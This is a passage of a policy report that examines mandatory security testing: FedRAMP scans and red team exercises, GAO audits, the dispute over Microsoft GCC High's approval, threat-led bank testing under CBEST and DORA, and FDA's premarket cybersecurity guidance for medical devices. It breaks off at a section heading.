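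In a proposal to revise its requirements for assessors, FedRAMP reported persistent problems with the quality of their documents and the accuracy and completeness of their testing, which had forced companies to resubmit packages several times. Assessors already had to pass a practical exam. FedRAMP proposed adding one for penetration testers, with multiple-choice questions and a live exercise on a small network. Its proposed training for testers began with the difference between a vulnerability scan and a penetration test, which the card industry had been explaining since 2008.

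### The red team exercise

Revision 5 of FedRAMP's controls took effect on 30 May 2023 and added a red team exercise. The exercise applies to Moderate and High services, according to Cloudaware's copy of the control, *CA-8(2) Red Team Exercises (M)(H)*. The assessment firm Schellman, which sells this work, says in *Recommendations For Self-Managed FedRAMP Red Team Exercises* (2024) that a cloud provider can hire an assessor to attack it, or use its own staff and have the assessor vouch for the exercise. Either way, Schellman says, the exercise happens every year, in addition to the penetration test.

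In principle this fills the gap in testing detection that MITRE identified, but FedRAMP gave companies little direction on how to run the exercise. The control refers them to the penetration test guidance, but the version current in May 2023, dated June 2022, had no rules for red team exercises. Schellman noted that FedRAMP was still working on further guidance. A company that uses its own staff gets testers who know the system better but are somewhat less independent.

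### Monthly scans and the list of open findings

Once a service is approved, the company's duties are a mixture of occasional attacks and frequent reports.

| Duty | How often | Who does it | Is it an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penetration test | Before approval, then at least every 12 months | Outside assessor | Yes |
| Red team exercise | Every year for Moderate and High services under Revision 5 | Assessor, or the company with an assessor's attestation | Yes |
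| Vulnerability scan | Every month | The company | No, it searches for known weaknesses |
| List of open findings, and inventory of systems | Every month | The company | No, it is a report |
| Assessment of security controls | Every year, for some of the controls | Outside assessor | Only the attack tests that form part of it |

Each month the company scans its operating systems, web applications and databases. For Moderate and High services, the scanner should log in to each machine where possible, since scanning a server only from the outside misses many of the vulnerabilities inside it. A company with 1,000 servers built from one template may scan a sample if an assessor validates the sample and the agency approves. FedRAMP recommends scanning everything outsiders can reach.

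The company adds each weakness to its list of open findings, which also includes those left over from the assessor's tests. Under the 2018 rules, it has 30 days to deal with a high-risk weakness from a scan, 90 days for a moderate one and 180 days for a low one. These deadlines are much firmer than the card industry's rule for penetration test findings, which lets the company decide how quickly to act based on its own view of the risk. But a high-risk weakness could still stay open for about two months without breaking the rules on monthly scans or 30-day fixes. If someone misconfigures a server just after one scan, the company may not discover the problem until the next, a month later, and then has another 30 days to fix it. Rules issued in 2026, which a later section covers, replace the monthly scan.

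A company can also ask the agency to accept a delay in fixing a flaw or a lower risk rating for it, or to agree that the scanner was wrong. Some requests are unavoidable, because scanners sometimes flag flaws that don't exist and a company can't install a patch its supplier hasn't written. At the yearly assessment, the assessor checks the findings the company has closed and the exceptions it has claimed, so outside confirmation of a repair may come many months after the company reported it.

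FedRAMP suggests escalating responses to companies that fall behind. An agency can ask for an explanation, then demand a formal plan of correction, then suspend its approval and finally withdraw it. In the 2025 playbook, five or more high-risk weaknesses older than 30 days call for an explanation, and five or more older than 60 days call for a plan. A company with four high-risk weaknesses could leave them open for a year without setting off either trigger. Agencies can choose which triggers to use. FedRAMP sensibly encourages companies to report incidents they would prefer to keep quiet, by promising that they will not face punishment for reporting one but may face escalation for hiding one.

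This system depends on somebody reading the reports. FedRAMP says in the playbook that it "does not currently have the capacity" to monitor every service approved under Revision 5. Each agency must do its own oversight, and the first agency to approve a service has no duty to monitor it for the others. When several agencies use the same service, the company runs a joint process, typically with a one-hour monthly meeting. Under one arrangement FedRAMP describes, a company's request counts as approved if no agency objects within a set period, and FedRAMP recommends two weeks. This is efficient if the agencies read the request, but if each assumes that another has read it, a request can be approved without anyone checking it.

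FedRAMP could also use the lists to calculate whether repairs are getting faster and whether the same problems return, since they record each weakness and how long it has been open. These are two of the better signs that mandatory testing is working. But MITRE noted in 2024 that the monitoring reports are not public and that nobody was trying to draw wider lessons from them. It recommended sending both the monitoring reports and the penetration test results to the government's cybersecurity agency. Verizon has published statistics on card companies' compliance, but outsiders cannot use FedRAMP's data, which is comparable or better.

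### What the auditors found

For its June 2026 report, GAO examined how the Departments of State, Transportation and Veterans Affairs and the Small Business Administration oversee their cloud services. To select them, GAO excluded agencies it had recently reviewed and the Department of Education, which faced a reorganisation, then randomly chose two agencies that use many cloud services and two that use fewer. At each agency, it looked at one ready-made application and one platform on which the agency builds its own software. Auditors asked for documents, interviewed officials and rated the agencies on monitoring, incident response and service contracts.

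Agencies fully performed continuous monitoring for three of the eight systems. To meet this standard, an agency needed a working plan and evidence that it had reviewed the company's reports, used tools to find weaknesses, and collected and read audit logs, which record who did what on the system. Transportation met all four requirements for both of its systems, and State met them for one.

Agencies could show that they had reviewed the companies' reports for six of the eight systems, including three of the five that fell short. The two exceptions were one system at State and one at the Small Business Administration. State told GAO that it held no monthly meetings with the company and that the responsible staff had moved in a reorganisation. The Small Business Administration also had no evidence of using tools to find weaknesses on either of its systems. Veterans Affairs reviewed the reports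 for both its systems but could not show that it collected or read audit logs.

The method also favours agencies that keep good records. Staff who read every report but kept no notes would score the same as staff who never opened one. GAO's draft faulted Transportation for lacking evidence about scanning tools on one system. The department then found the documents, and GAO withdrew the criticism. By GAO's scoring rule, this raised the number of fully monitored systems from two to three, although the system's security had not changed. A record that someone reviewed a report also does not show that they understood it or pressed the company about a late repair.

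An earlier review, GAO's *Cloud Security* (2023), covered four other agencies: Agriculture, Homeland Security, Labor and the Treasury. None fully followed all six practices GAO examined. GAO made 35 recommendations, and by April 2026 the agencies had not fully carried out nine of them. It rated monitoring as partial for all three of Agriculture's systems. *What is the GAO Cloud Security study?*, a page by Wiz, which sells cloud security software, reports that 20% of systems across the four agencies had full monitoring. HSToday, a homeland security news site, reported that the agencies had monitoring plans but did not always follow them.

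The share in 2026 was 37.5%, but this is not evidence of improvement, because GAO deliberately chose different agencies and both groups were small. GAO warns that the 2026 sample does not represent the government as a whole. Across the two reviews, though, GAO found the same sort of gap at seven of the eight agencies, and other auditors have found it too. In March 2026 the federal inspectors general drew on 35 audit reports from 2014 to 2024 for the Federal Audit Executive Council's *Best Practices for Federal Agencies to Strengthen Cloud Security*. Two of its six recommendations were to oversee cloud companies and to monitor systems effectively.

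These audits cover FedRAMP's monthly reporting far more than its attack tests. None of GAO's four monitoring criteria in 2026 covered the quality of a penetration test or whether an agency had acted on one. There is therefore reasonably good evidence that some agencies neglect the reports they receive, but almost none on whether the attack tests find and remove weaknesses.

### GCC High: five years of review, then approval

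Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) is a version of Microsoft's Office 365 for sensitive government work. It includes email, the Teams messaging service and many other products. In March 2026 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of how GCC High won FedRAMP approval. The investigation was based on internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and on interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors.

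An outside assessor and Justice Department staff reviewed GCC High, and the department approved it by early 2020 and soon deployed it. FedRAMP received the package in April 2020. FedRAMP requires companies to encrypt data as it travels between servers, so its reviewers asked for diagrams showing where each service in GCC High encrypted and decrypted data. Microsoft replied that this was too difficult. The reviewers then asked for diagrams of the email service alone. According to a former reviewer, Microsoft took months to send a paper on its encryption strategy, and the paper still left out those details. Other reviewers told ProPublica that Amazon and Google routinely supplied such diagrams.

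Two assessment firms hired by Microsoft, Coalfire and later Kratos, also had doubts, according to the former reviewer. They told FedRAMP privately in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get the information they needed to assess the product properly. ProPublica found that FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to use this private channel for criticisms they did not want to raise with clients or put in official reports. FedRAMP later thought Kratos should press Microsoft harder, so it put the firm on a corrective plan that could have led to the loss of its accreditation.

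In October 2023, after 480 hours of review and 18 technical sessions, FedRAMP's acting director ended the process and told Microsoft to start again. Microsoft and the Justice Department objected. A new director restarted the review in 2024 with a new team, which set the diagrams aside and looked at other evidence. It finished reviewing only two of the many services, email and Teams. In its summary, the team reported basic problems with scanning for weaknesses and fixing them on time, and a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

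FedRAMP approved GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024. The team explained in its summary that refusal would affect several agencies already using the product. The approval came with conditions for continued oversight and a cover report warning agencies of unknown risks and urging them to examine the package carefully.

Microsoft disputes much of this account. It told ProPublica that it had supplied comprehensive documentation, fixed problems where possible and met the conditions of the approval. John Bergin, its representative in the talks, said FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams, so "there was always something missing". Microsoft also said it never received the review team's critical findings. *Built on Trust* (Lorimer, 2026), a Microsoft blog post published that March, called the reporting flawed and the review exhaustive. It correctly noted that approving a service with a list of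 open findings is normal FedRAMP practice, but did not mention the diagrams.

Kratos stood by its assessment, saying it "absolutely refutes" the idea that it would approve a product it could not fully vet. It said Microsoft had submitted every diagram the rules required. Kratos also disagreed with the corrective plan and did not regard its conversations with FedRAMP as a private channel. Coalfire declined to answer questions. GSA did not respond to questions about GCC High, but it denied that FedRAMP's system creates an inherent conflict of interest for auditors who meet professional standards. It said assessors should put problems in a formal finding so that the company can fix them, and described FedRAMP's role as "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough" but to give agencies enough information to decide.

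The private channel is the most revealing detail about assessors paid by the companies they assess. If the former reviewer is right, the firms had serious doubts that they would not put in a report their client would read. Even if Kratos is right about its own work, a regulator that invites confidential criticism from assessors presumably expects their official reports to omit some of it. But assessors can also be too lenient because they lack skill or time, or because the rules are vague, and a single disputed case can't separate these causes from the effect of being paid by the client. Experiments that change who pays the auditor, discussed in a later section, are better evidence of that effect.

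Letting agencies use GCC High before its review was finished probably did more damage than the payment arrangement. FedRAMP's rules allowed this, and FedRAMP advertised the product on its Marketplace as "in process". Refusing approval in 2020 would have been awkward mainly for the Justice Department. By 2024 other agencies and defence contractors depended on the product, so refusal would have been disruptive across the government, and Microsoft had less reason to produce the diagrams. The Justice Department also had a case for using the cloud, which it considered an improvement on its old data centres. But when withdrawing a product would be this disruptive, a reviewer can do little except attach conditions, and those conditions rely on the same agencies and monthly reports that GAO found deficient.

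The case provides very little evidence about penetration tests, because the dispute was about documents and ProPublica does not report what testers found in GCC High. Missing diagrams do not prove that any data travelled unencrypted, and ProPublica does not report a breach of GCC High. Chinese hackers broke into GCC, a cheaper Microsoft government service that FedRAMP had approved, in 2023, but this does not show that GCC's penetration test was poor.

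A better penetration test would not have settled the argument either. A tester can prove that a path is unsafe by intercepting readable data on it, but finding none would not show that the hundreds of other paths are safe. Testers also cannot detect some risks. In 2025 ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers based in China to maintain government systems, including GCC High. The security plan that Microsoft gave the Justice Department did not mention them. The company says it told officials before 2020 and has since ended the practice. FedRAMP's testers start from the security plan's diagrams and descriptions when they decide what to attack, so if those are incomplete, they may never test the part of the system that most needs it.

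## Banks: attack tests run with the supervisor, 2014 to 2026

Banking supervisors in the UK and the European Union decide which banks must undergo attack tests, approve the targets and testers, and follow each attack from week to week while the bank's defenders know nothing about it. Their involvement closes several loopholes in the card industry's rules, which largely let companies choose the scope and testers. But testers of British financial firms report much the same basic weaknesses every year, and the published summaries are too vague to show whether a bank improves from one test to the next.

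### Why ordinary penetration tests were not enough

The Bank of England, which supervises British banks, launched a testing programme called CBEST in 2014. Penetration tests already existed, but they often examine a single system. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), which governs the EU's version of these tests, calls ordinary penetration tests detailed and useful but says they do not assess a full targeted attack on an organisation's people, processes and technology. Even if a tester finds a bank's payment software sound, a criminal could phone the help desk, talk an employee into resetting an administrator's password, and send payments from that account.

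CBEST is also meant to protect the wider economy, not just the bank being tested. If a large bank can't send payments, its customers' employees may go unpaid and other banks may run short of money. The Bank of England's *2023 CBEST thematic* (2023), one of its yearly summaries of test results, describes a "golden thread" that links the testing to real threats, the firm's activities and the possible effect on the economy. CBEST testers therefore start from the services the economy depends on and imitate the attackers most likely to target them.

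The European Central Bank (ECB) published a similar framework, TIBER-EU (Threat Intelligence-Based Ethical Red Teaming), in May 2018. According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU SSM Implementation Guide*, the framework was meant to replace differing practices with tests that authorities across the EU would accept, so that a bank operating in several countries could run a single test. National authorities adopted their own versions, such as TIBER-DE and TIBER-ES.

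TIBER-EU is not binding. The EU made the tests compulsory for large institutions through the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which was adopted in December 2022 and has applied since 17 January 2025. DORA required the Commission's detailed rules to follow TIBER-EU, a voluntary method that had already been in use for several years.

### One test from start to finish

Under the EU rules, a large bank's test begins with a letter from the authority in charge of testing. The bank then has three months to send a project plan, a code name for the test and the name of the employee who will run it. That employee leads a control team, a small group of senior staff who know about the test. Some of them must have roles in which they would hear when colleagues detect a break-in, so that they can stop the bank from reporting the fake attack to the authorities.

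Within six months of the letter, the bank proposes which of its critical functions the testers should attack. It has to consider how far other firms rely on each function, whether another provider could take it over, and what its failure would do to the financial system. Paying wages would be an obvious choice. The bank's top management and then the authority approve the list. The testers' objectives are called flags, and one might be to insert a false payment into the wage file.

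A specialist firm then gathers threat intelligence, which typically takes about four weeks. It studies which attackers might target the bank and what they could find out about its staff and systems. The control team's leader picks at least three scenarios from the firm's proposals, and no more than one may depart from current threats. The bank can't just pick easy scenarios, because the authority must approve the intelligence report that contains them. In the Bank of England's *2025 CBEST thematic* (2025), the most frequent scenarios were attacks through a supplier, attempts to deceive staff, and malicious insiders.

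The testers next attack the bank's live systems for at least 12 weeks. The defenders, known as the blue team, do not know about the test. The testers report to the control team and the authority's test managers at least once a week. If the testers get stuck, the control team can give them a "leg-up", such as a login to an internal computer, so that the attack can move on to its later stages. This uses the time well but makes the result harder to interpret, because a real attacker might have failed at that point or kept trying for longer than the test allowed.

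If the defenders notice the testers, the control team proposes a way to continue the test in secret. In exceptional cases, and as a last resort, the testers and defenders can continue it together openly, and that time still counts towards the 12 weeks.

After the attack, the control team tells the defenders what happened. The testers have four weeks to write their report. Within ten weeks of the end of the attack, the defenders write their own report, and both sides replay the attack together. For example, the testers might explain that they used a stolen login at two in the morning. The defenders can then check whether the system recorded the login, whether it raised an alert, and whether somebody dismissed the alert. The two teams also explore weaknesses they have agreed on and attacks the testers had no time to try.

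The replay is probably the most useful addition in the procedure, and the card industry's tests have no comparable stage. An ordinary report describes how the testers got in, while the replay also shows each point where the bank could have stopped them.

Once the authority is satisfied with both reports, the bank has eight weeks to submit a summary and a repair plan. For each finding, the plan must explain the cause, the proposed remedy, when the bank expects to finish it, who is responsible, and the risk of leaving the weakness in place. The regulation sets no deadline for the repairs and does not require a retest, although the card rules do.

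Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the bank carried out the test according to the rules. The attestation doesn't cover how secure the bank is, so a bank can receive one even if it did very badly in the test. The authority can refuse to issue it if, for example, the defenders learned of the test in advance.

If a bank used all the time allowed at each stage and the attack lasted the minimum time, the process would take about 14 months from the first letter to the repair plan, excluding any time the authority spends on approvals.

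### Who must be tested, and by whom

Article 26 of DORA, *Advanced testing of ICT tools, systems and processes based on TLPT* (2022), requires selected institutions to run a threat-led penetration test at least every three years. Each test must cover several or all of the institution's critical or important functions. The authority can ask an institution to test more or less often, depending on its risks.

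The delegated regulation explains who is selected. By default, the duty covers:

- banks that regulators have classed as systemically important, globally or nationally, and members of their groups;
- payment companies that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years;
- electronic money companies above the same threshold, or with more than €40 billion of electronic money outstanding;
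- central securities depositories, which keep the records of who owns shares and bonds, and central counterparties, which stand between buyers and sellers;
- the largest electronic trading venues and insurers.

The authority can exempt an institution on this list if its risks don't justify a test, and it can add others. The Commission limits the duty this way because the tests are complex and risky. The card rules, by contrast, can require a shop with eight employees to have a penetration test.

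DORA also covers the suppliers that many banks rely on for their most important systems. Under Article 30, a contract for technology that supports critical functions must oblige the supplier to take part in the bank's test and cooperate fully. PCI DSS is more lenient, since a shared cloud host can refuse its customers' testers if it shows evidence of its own tests.

An outside testing team needs a manager with at least five years' experience and two other testers with at least two years each. Together they must have worked on at least five earlier penetration or red team tests, and their firm needs five references and professional insurance. The intelligence provider must always be an outside firm. If one company supplies both testers and intelligence, it must keep the two teams separate.

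The large banks that the ECB supervises must use outside testers every time. Other institutions may use their own employees if the authority agrees. The internal team needs a leader and at least two others, all of whom have worked for the institution or its group's technology provider for the past 12 months. At least every third test must use only outside testers, since a mixed team counts as internal. On a three-year cycle, an institution could go nine years between fully external tests, which is a long time to rely on employees who may have grown used to the systems they attack.

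For those banks, the ECB is the testing authority, though it can assign national teams to oversee a test on its behalf. A test manager approves the scope and can object to a proposed testing firm. If a bank breaks the rules and does not correct the problem, the ECB can end the test and require another.

| Part of the duty | Threat-led tests under DORA |
|---|---|
| What the test covers | Several or all critical functions, on live systems, including relevant suppliers |
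| Who tests | Outside testers for the largest banks; elsewhere, approved internal testers for up to two tests in three |
| How often | At least every three years, unless the authority changes the interval |
| What the institution must fix | It proposes a remedy for every finding, with no fixed deadline or compulsory retest |
| Who sees the results | The institution, the testing authority and its supervisors |
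| What follows from failure | The authority can refuse to certify a badly run test; supervisors assess the results and the repair plan |

The bank still hires and pays its testers, as merchants and cloud companies do. But it can't quietly leave out its weakest system or hire a firm with no relevant experience, because the authority checks the choice of systems and testers before the attack starts. This is a stronger safeguard than only reading the report afterwards, because nobody can tell from the report what a better test would have found.

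The supervisor's presence also gives a bank a reason to make the test less revealing, if the bank expects the supervisor to hold the results against it. The ECB calls the test "an effective supervisory tool" as well as a learning experience. In response to this problem, the Commission encourages authorities, but doesn't require them, to keep test managers from supervising the same bank during the test. This separation may make the bank more candid during the attack, but its regular supervisors still read the results, so it can still worry about how they will use them.

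### What the British tests keep finding

The UK has the longest published series of results from tests of this kind. The Bank of England and its Prudential Regulation Authority publish it jointly with the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA). The participants include insurers, asset managers and financial infrastructure companies as well as banks.

| Cycle | Tests covered | Total published |
|---|---|---|
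| 2021 | 20 firms | More than 400 findings |
| 2022 | 14 firms | More than 350 findings |
| 2023 | Not stated | None |
| 2024 | Not stated | None |
| 2025 | 13 assessments | 469 successful tactics |

The first two totals come from covering letters, the Bank of England's *2021 CBEST thematic findings* (2021) and its *2022 CBEST thematic findings* (2023). They average more than 20 findings per firm in 2021 and more than 25 in 2022. The increase is poor evidence that security got worse, because the participants and the functions attacked can differ from year to year, and one tester may split into three findings a problem that another reports as one. The 2025 total counts successful steps in attacks, about 36 per test, so it can't be compared with the earlier totals.

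The Bank of England did not publish the detailed appendix for 2022. The FCA's *Cyber resilience good practice for firms* describes the 2023 summary as the first published in full. Outsiders can therefore compare the weaknesses only from 2023 onwards. The Bank of England's *2024 CBEST thematic* (2024) provides the middle year of that comparison.

| Weakness | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
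| Weak password practices or carelessly stored login details | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Accounts with more access than they need | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poorly separated networks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Badly configured systems | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unpatched systems | Not listed | Yes | Yes |
| Critical systems without a second login check | Yes | Yes | In the advice only |
| Gaps in logging or detection | Yes | Yes | Yes |
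| Job adverts or social media that reveal useful details | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Most of these weaknesses are ordinary. In 2025 testers found passwords in spreadsheets and on open shared drives, and help desks that barely checked who was calling. In 2024 some firms detected the testers but failed to contain them. Some also lacked secure channels for coordinating their response, so an intruder could have watched the defenders plan it. *UK cyber tests show banks' struggle with cybersecurity basics*, in American Banker, notes that banks already use a public database of known software flaws to guide their patching, but the testers still found unpatched systems.

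The same kinds of weakness return every year, but this does not prove that the tests have failed. The summaries list common problems but don't give the number of firms that had each one or show whether any firm had the same problem at its previous test. If different firms take part each year, the list could stay the same even if every firm fixed everything its testers found.

A list of this kind also changes slowly as banks improve. Suppose a bank has 50,000 user accounts, each with an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of having its password stored carelessly. The chance of at least one such password is over 99%, and halving the rate of carelessness lowers it only to about 92%. Testers with 12 weeks to look may well find one in either case, so "carelessly stored passwords" would stay on the list even though the bank had half as many. A count of such passwords, or the time testers needed to find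 the first one, would be more informative.

The 2023 summary describes some firms with good defences, including passwords that resisted cracking, well-divided networks, and security staff who removed the attackers before they could affect an important service. Firms with mature security were more likely to disrupt even sophisticated attacks. This suggests that the tests can distinguish strong defences from weak ones, but not that testing improved those defences. The 2024 and 2025 summaries don't list successes in a comparable way, so it's unclear from them whether such firms became more common.

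Firms' self-assessments are a poor substitute for test results. As part of CBEST, firms rate how well they collect and use intelligence about attackers. In 2023 and 2024, day-to-day intelligence work was among their weakest areas. In 2025, most firms rated it their strongest, and the scores beat their targets in every area. The 2025 participants may have been better, but testers were still getting in that year with exposed passwords, which a self-assessment would probably not have revealed.

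The regulators describe how firms should repair weaknesses in much more detail than how firms have repaired them. In the 2021 and 2022 letters, they say that repair plans agreed with supervisors will remain the main way of dealing with the weaknesses found. By 2025 they were warning that quick fixes often leave the underlying problem in place, so weaknesses recur. A bank might delete an exposed password without asking why staff keep passwords in spreadsheets. The regulators recommend checking that each repair works in practice, with oversight from risk managers and internal auditors. None of the summaries includes how long repairs took or what share passed such a check. Those figures would be the best evidence of whether the programme makes firms safer, and the supervisors are well placed to collect them.

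### The first compulsory round in the EU

DORA's record is only beginning, since the delegated regulation took effect on 8 July 2025. A bank that received its letter that day and used the full time at each stage would submit its repair plan around September 2026. The ECB does not count voluntary TIBER tests held since DORA began to apply, so a bank that took one must still take the compulsory test. With a three-year cycle, many institutions will probably finish their first compulsory test after 2026, and repeat findings at the same bank will take years longer to appear.

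In November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest supervisory review found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and gave nearly three quarters poor scores. The review covers much more than attack tests, so it does not measure whether they work, but it does suggest that the first compulsory tests will find many weaknesses to fix. Regulators advised banks and insurers in the same month to make their boards responsible for cyber security, according to *Financial watchdogs urge banks to bolster cyber resilience* (Shepherd, 2026).

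### Cost, danger and secrecy

These tests are expensive. Even the minimum team of three testers, working full time for the minimum 12 weeks, does 36 person-weeks of skilled work. The bank must also pay for threat intelligence and keep senior staff on the control team for perhaps a year. The Commission limits the expense mainly by testing only institutions whose failure could do wide damage. It also favours joint tests for members of a group that share systems, and allows several institutions to pool a test of a common supplier. These measures seem reasonable for a systemically important bank, but they would not make the method affordable for most small firms. In 2024 the British regulators introduced a companion scheme, STAR-FS, to extend threat-led testing to a wider range of firms.

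The shortage of qualified testers is harder to solve. In exceptional circumstances, the delegated regulation lets institutions hire testers who don't meet its requirements, as long as they address the added risk and record how. Without this exception, an institution might be unable to hold its test, but if the exception became routine, the strict requirements would mean little. The Bank of England also wants firms to change their testing company between CBEST assessments, and says regulators will question firms that don't. A new tester may spot what the last one missed and has less of a relationship with the bank to protect. But changing companies works only if there are enough good ones to choose from, and a new one will take longer to learn the bank's systems.

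The Commission acknowledges that attacking live systems could crash a critical system or destroy or expose data. Its safeguards include a risk assessment beforehand, insurance and a power to suspend the test. Testers must not deliberately interrupt critical functions, and they must remove their tools afterwards. The ECB's guide adds that contracts should forbid testers to bribe, threaten or blackmail employees, although real criminals may use these methods. Testing a copy would be safer but would provide little evidence of whether the defenders would notice an intruder on the real system. For a bank that criminals are attacking anyway, a supervised attack that can be stopped at any moment is probably worth the risk. This would be easier to judge if supervisors published how often tests have caused damage.

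Three years is also a long time between tests, since a bank may replace much of its software in that period. DORA partly fills the gap by requiring institutions to run ordinary tests on critical systems at least once a year and after larger changes, as Austria's financial supervisor, the FMA, explains in its guidance, *DORA*. These tests can find new software flaws and check earlier repairs, but they don't usually test the defenders. An annual threat-led test would hardly be practical, because one can take 14 months. A shorter unannounced exercise in the years between, aimed at the failures found in the last replay, would be a cheaper way to see whether the defenders had learned from it.

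Of the objections to these tests, secrecy is the hardest to answer. Supervisors have good reason to use code names and restrict reports, to keep each bank's report from criminals. That doesn't explain why the Bank of England published the number of tests in 2021, 2022 and 2025 but not in 2023 and 2024, or why no summary gives repair times. With only 13 to 20 tests a year, a very detailed breakdown might identify a bank, but figures pooled over several years would avoid this. The regulators could publish, for example, how many firms had the same weakness at two successive tests, and how often the defenders detected the testers before they reached a flag. Criminals would learn very little from these figures, and outsiders could judge whether twelve years of tests have made banks harder to attack.

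## Medical devices: testing before sale and duties after it, 2014 to 2026

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether a company may sell a medical device in the United States, so it can examine the device's security before hospitals use it. FDA expects manufacturers to submit a penetration test report, although the statute doesn't mention one. After the sale, the statute requires manufacturers to monitor the device for weaknesses and issue patches, but not to conduct another penetration test.

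### From advice to law

FDA published non-binding guidance in 2014 on device security before sale, and in 2016 on security after sale. According to GAO's *Medical Device Cybersecurity* (2023), the 2016 guidance says that a manufacturer that learns of a weakness with an unacceptable risk of harm to patients should tell hospitals and other users within 30 days and distribute a fix within 60. FDA officials told GAO that they took security into account when reviewing devices, whether or not a formal requirement existed.

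Congress turned part of this into law in December 2022 by adding section 524B to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act. The section applies to submissions made since 29 March 2023 for "cyber devices", which contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. FDA interprets the ability to connect broadly. A USB port is enough, because someone could use it to connect the device even if the manufacturer never intended that.

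In a notice that March, FDA (2023) said it generally would not refuse submissions before October solely because they lacked the new information. FDA's Suzanne Schwartz (2023), in *CDRH Recognizes 10-Year Anniversary of Cybersecurity Program*, confirmed that this grace period had ended and that new guidance had replaced the 2014 version. FDA proposed a further section on the new law in *Select Updates for the Premarket Cybersecurity Guidance* (2024) and adopted it in June 2025, as it announced in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2025). The current version, *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), dates from 3 February 2026, the day after the agency's revised manufacturing quality rules took effect.

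### What the law requires and what FDA recommends

Suppose a company makes an infusion pump, which delivers drugs into a patient's vein and receives dose limits over the hospital's Wi-Fi. Under section 524B, published in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, the company must give FDA a plan for finding and dealing with security weaknesses after sale. The plan must include a procedure for coordinated disclosure, which lets outside researchers report a flaw and agree with the company on when to publish it.

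The company must also have processes that provide "reasonable assurance" that the pump and related systems are secure, and it must supply patches. It can fix unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle if it can justify the timing, but it must fix critical ones as soon as possible if they could cause uncontrolled risks.

Finally, the company must provide a software bill of materials, a list of the pump's software components, including those it bought or took from open-source projects. The list helps when many products share a flawed component. FDA cites two sets of flaws, URGENT/11 and SweynTooth, that raised safety concerns across many kinds of devices because the manufacturers had used the same outside components.

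Penetration tests appear only in the guidance. FDA explains there that "should" means a recommendation and that a manufacturer can satisfy the law in another way.

| Part of the duty | Section 524B | FDA's 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| What the test covers | No attack test specified | The device and the systems it connects to |
| Who tests | Not specified | Employees or outsiders with enough independence from the designers |
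| How often | Not specified | Before submission, then at regular intervals after sale, "e.g., annually" |
| What the manufacturer must fix | Unacceptable weaknesses on a regular cycle, critical ones as soon as possible | It should explain any finding it leaves or postpones |
| Who sees the results | FDA gets the plan and the list of components | FDA also gets the test reports |
| What follows from failure | FDA can keep the device off the market | No direct penalty, but weak evidence can leave FDA unconvinced |

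Congress also let the government add requirements through regulation, the obvious way to make penetration tests compulsory, but FDA has so far only recommended them. A recommendation is easy to update, and the agency has issued three versions of the guidance since September 2023. With only a recommendation, though, a manufacturer can't be sure in advance what evidence a reviewer would accept in place of a test.

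### The penetration test report

FDA recommends that the report on the pump's test cover:

- the testers' technical expertise and their independence from the people who designed the pump;
- the scope of the test;
- how long it lasted;
- the methods the testers used;
- the results, findings and observations.

If an outside firm did the testing, the manufacturer should submit that firm's original report, which makes it harder to omit or play down unfavorable findings. The manufacturer should also assess each finding and explain why it won't fix any of them or will leave them for a later version. If it postpones a fix, it should say when the new version will come out, whether pumps sold in the meantime will get it, and how long it will take to reach them.

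Those details let a reviewer spot some token tests. A two-day test of a pump with Wi-Fi, a mobile app and a cloud server would look inadequate, and so would one that left out the server. But FDA sets no minimum length and, unlike bank supervisors, doesn't approve the scope or the testers beforehand. FDA's list also omits a retest, although the agency wants evidence that the device's security controls work.

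The guidance explains why security findings need different treatment from ordinary software faults. Suppose the pump freezes when it receives a particular garbled message, which happens by chance once in several years of use. A manufacturer might reasonably leave such a fault alone. But an attacker who discovers it can send the message every minute, so the risk depends on how easily someone could trigger the fault on purpose.

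FDA also recommends tests that a short penetration test might leave out. These include fuzz testing, which feeds a device large amounts of malformed data, and searches of the code for built-in passwords. It wants evidence of protection against attacks that could harm many patients at once. FDA gives the example of a ward where all the bedside monitors restart together and there are too few staff to watch every patient.

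### How a recommendation becomes a condition of sale

Most devices that need FDA's permission reach the market through a process called 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that a new device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Riskier devices need premarket approval, which is a fuller review. Most of the lowest-risk devices need neither, so section 524B doesn't apply to them, although FDA's recommendations do.

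The pump company submits its 510(k) through an electronic form. FDA puts the submission on hold if the cybersecurity section contains inaccurate responses or lacks relevant attachments, according to *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)*. A reviewer then examines the content. In one example from the guidance, software that raises alarms at a nursing station lacks the encryption needed against a newly discovered threat, so the reviewer asks for more test data. If the data are inadequate, FDA would probably find the software not substantially equivalent to the older product, and the company couldn't sell it based on that submission.

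A manufacturer could offer other evidence instead of a penetration test, but it would have to persuade a reviewer whose agency recommends the test, and its product would earn nothing in the meantime. A test will usually cost less than a long argument. Bloomberg Government's *FDA Cyber Guidance Sets Priorities for Medical Device Companies* (2026) accordingly advises companies to check their practices against the guidance even though it isn't binding.

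FDA reviewers worked somewhat like this before section 524B existed. According to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*, the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services found in 2018 that reviewers often asked for more information when a submission's security documents were thin or unclear. They also applied what they knew about threats to one device when reviewing similar ones. The inspector general still wanted FDA to make security a more regular part of the review. Section 524B gave reviewers a specific legal basis for requests they were already making.

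FDA is in a much stronger position than FedRAMP was in the GCC High case, where agencies were already using the product by the time reviewers lost confidence in it. FDA reviews a device such as a pump before it is sold, so no one relies on it yet. Delay costs the manufacturer money, which gives it a reason to produce the missing documents quickly.

### How often security holds up a device

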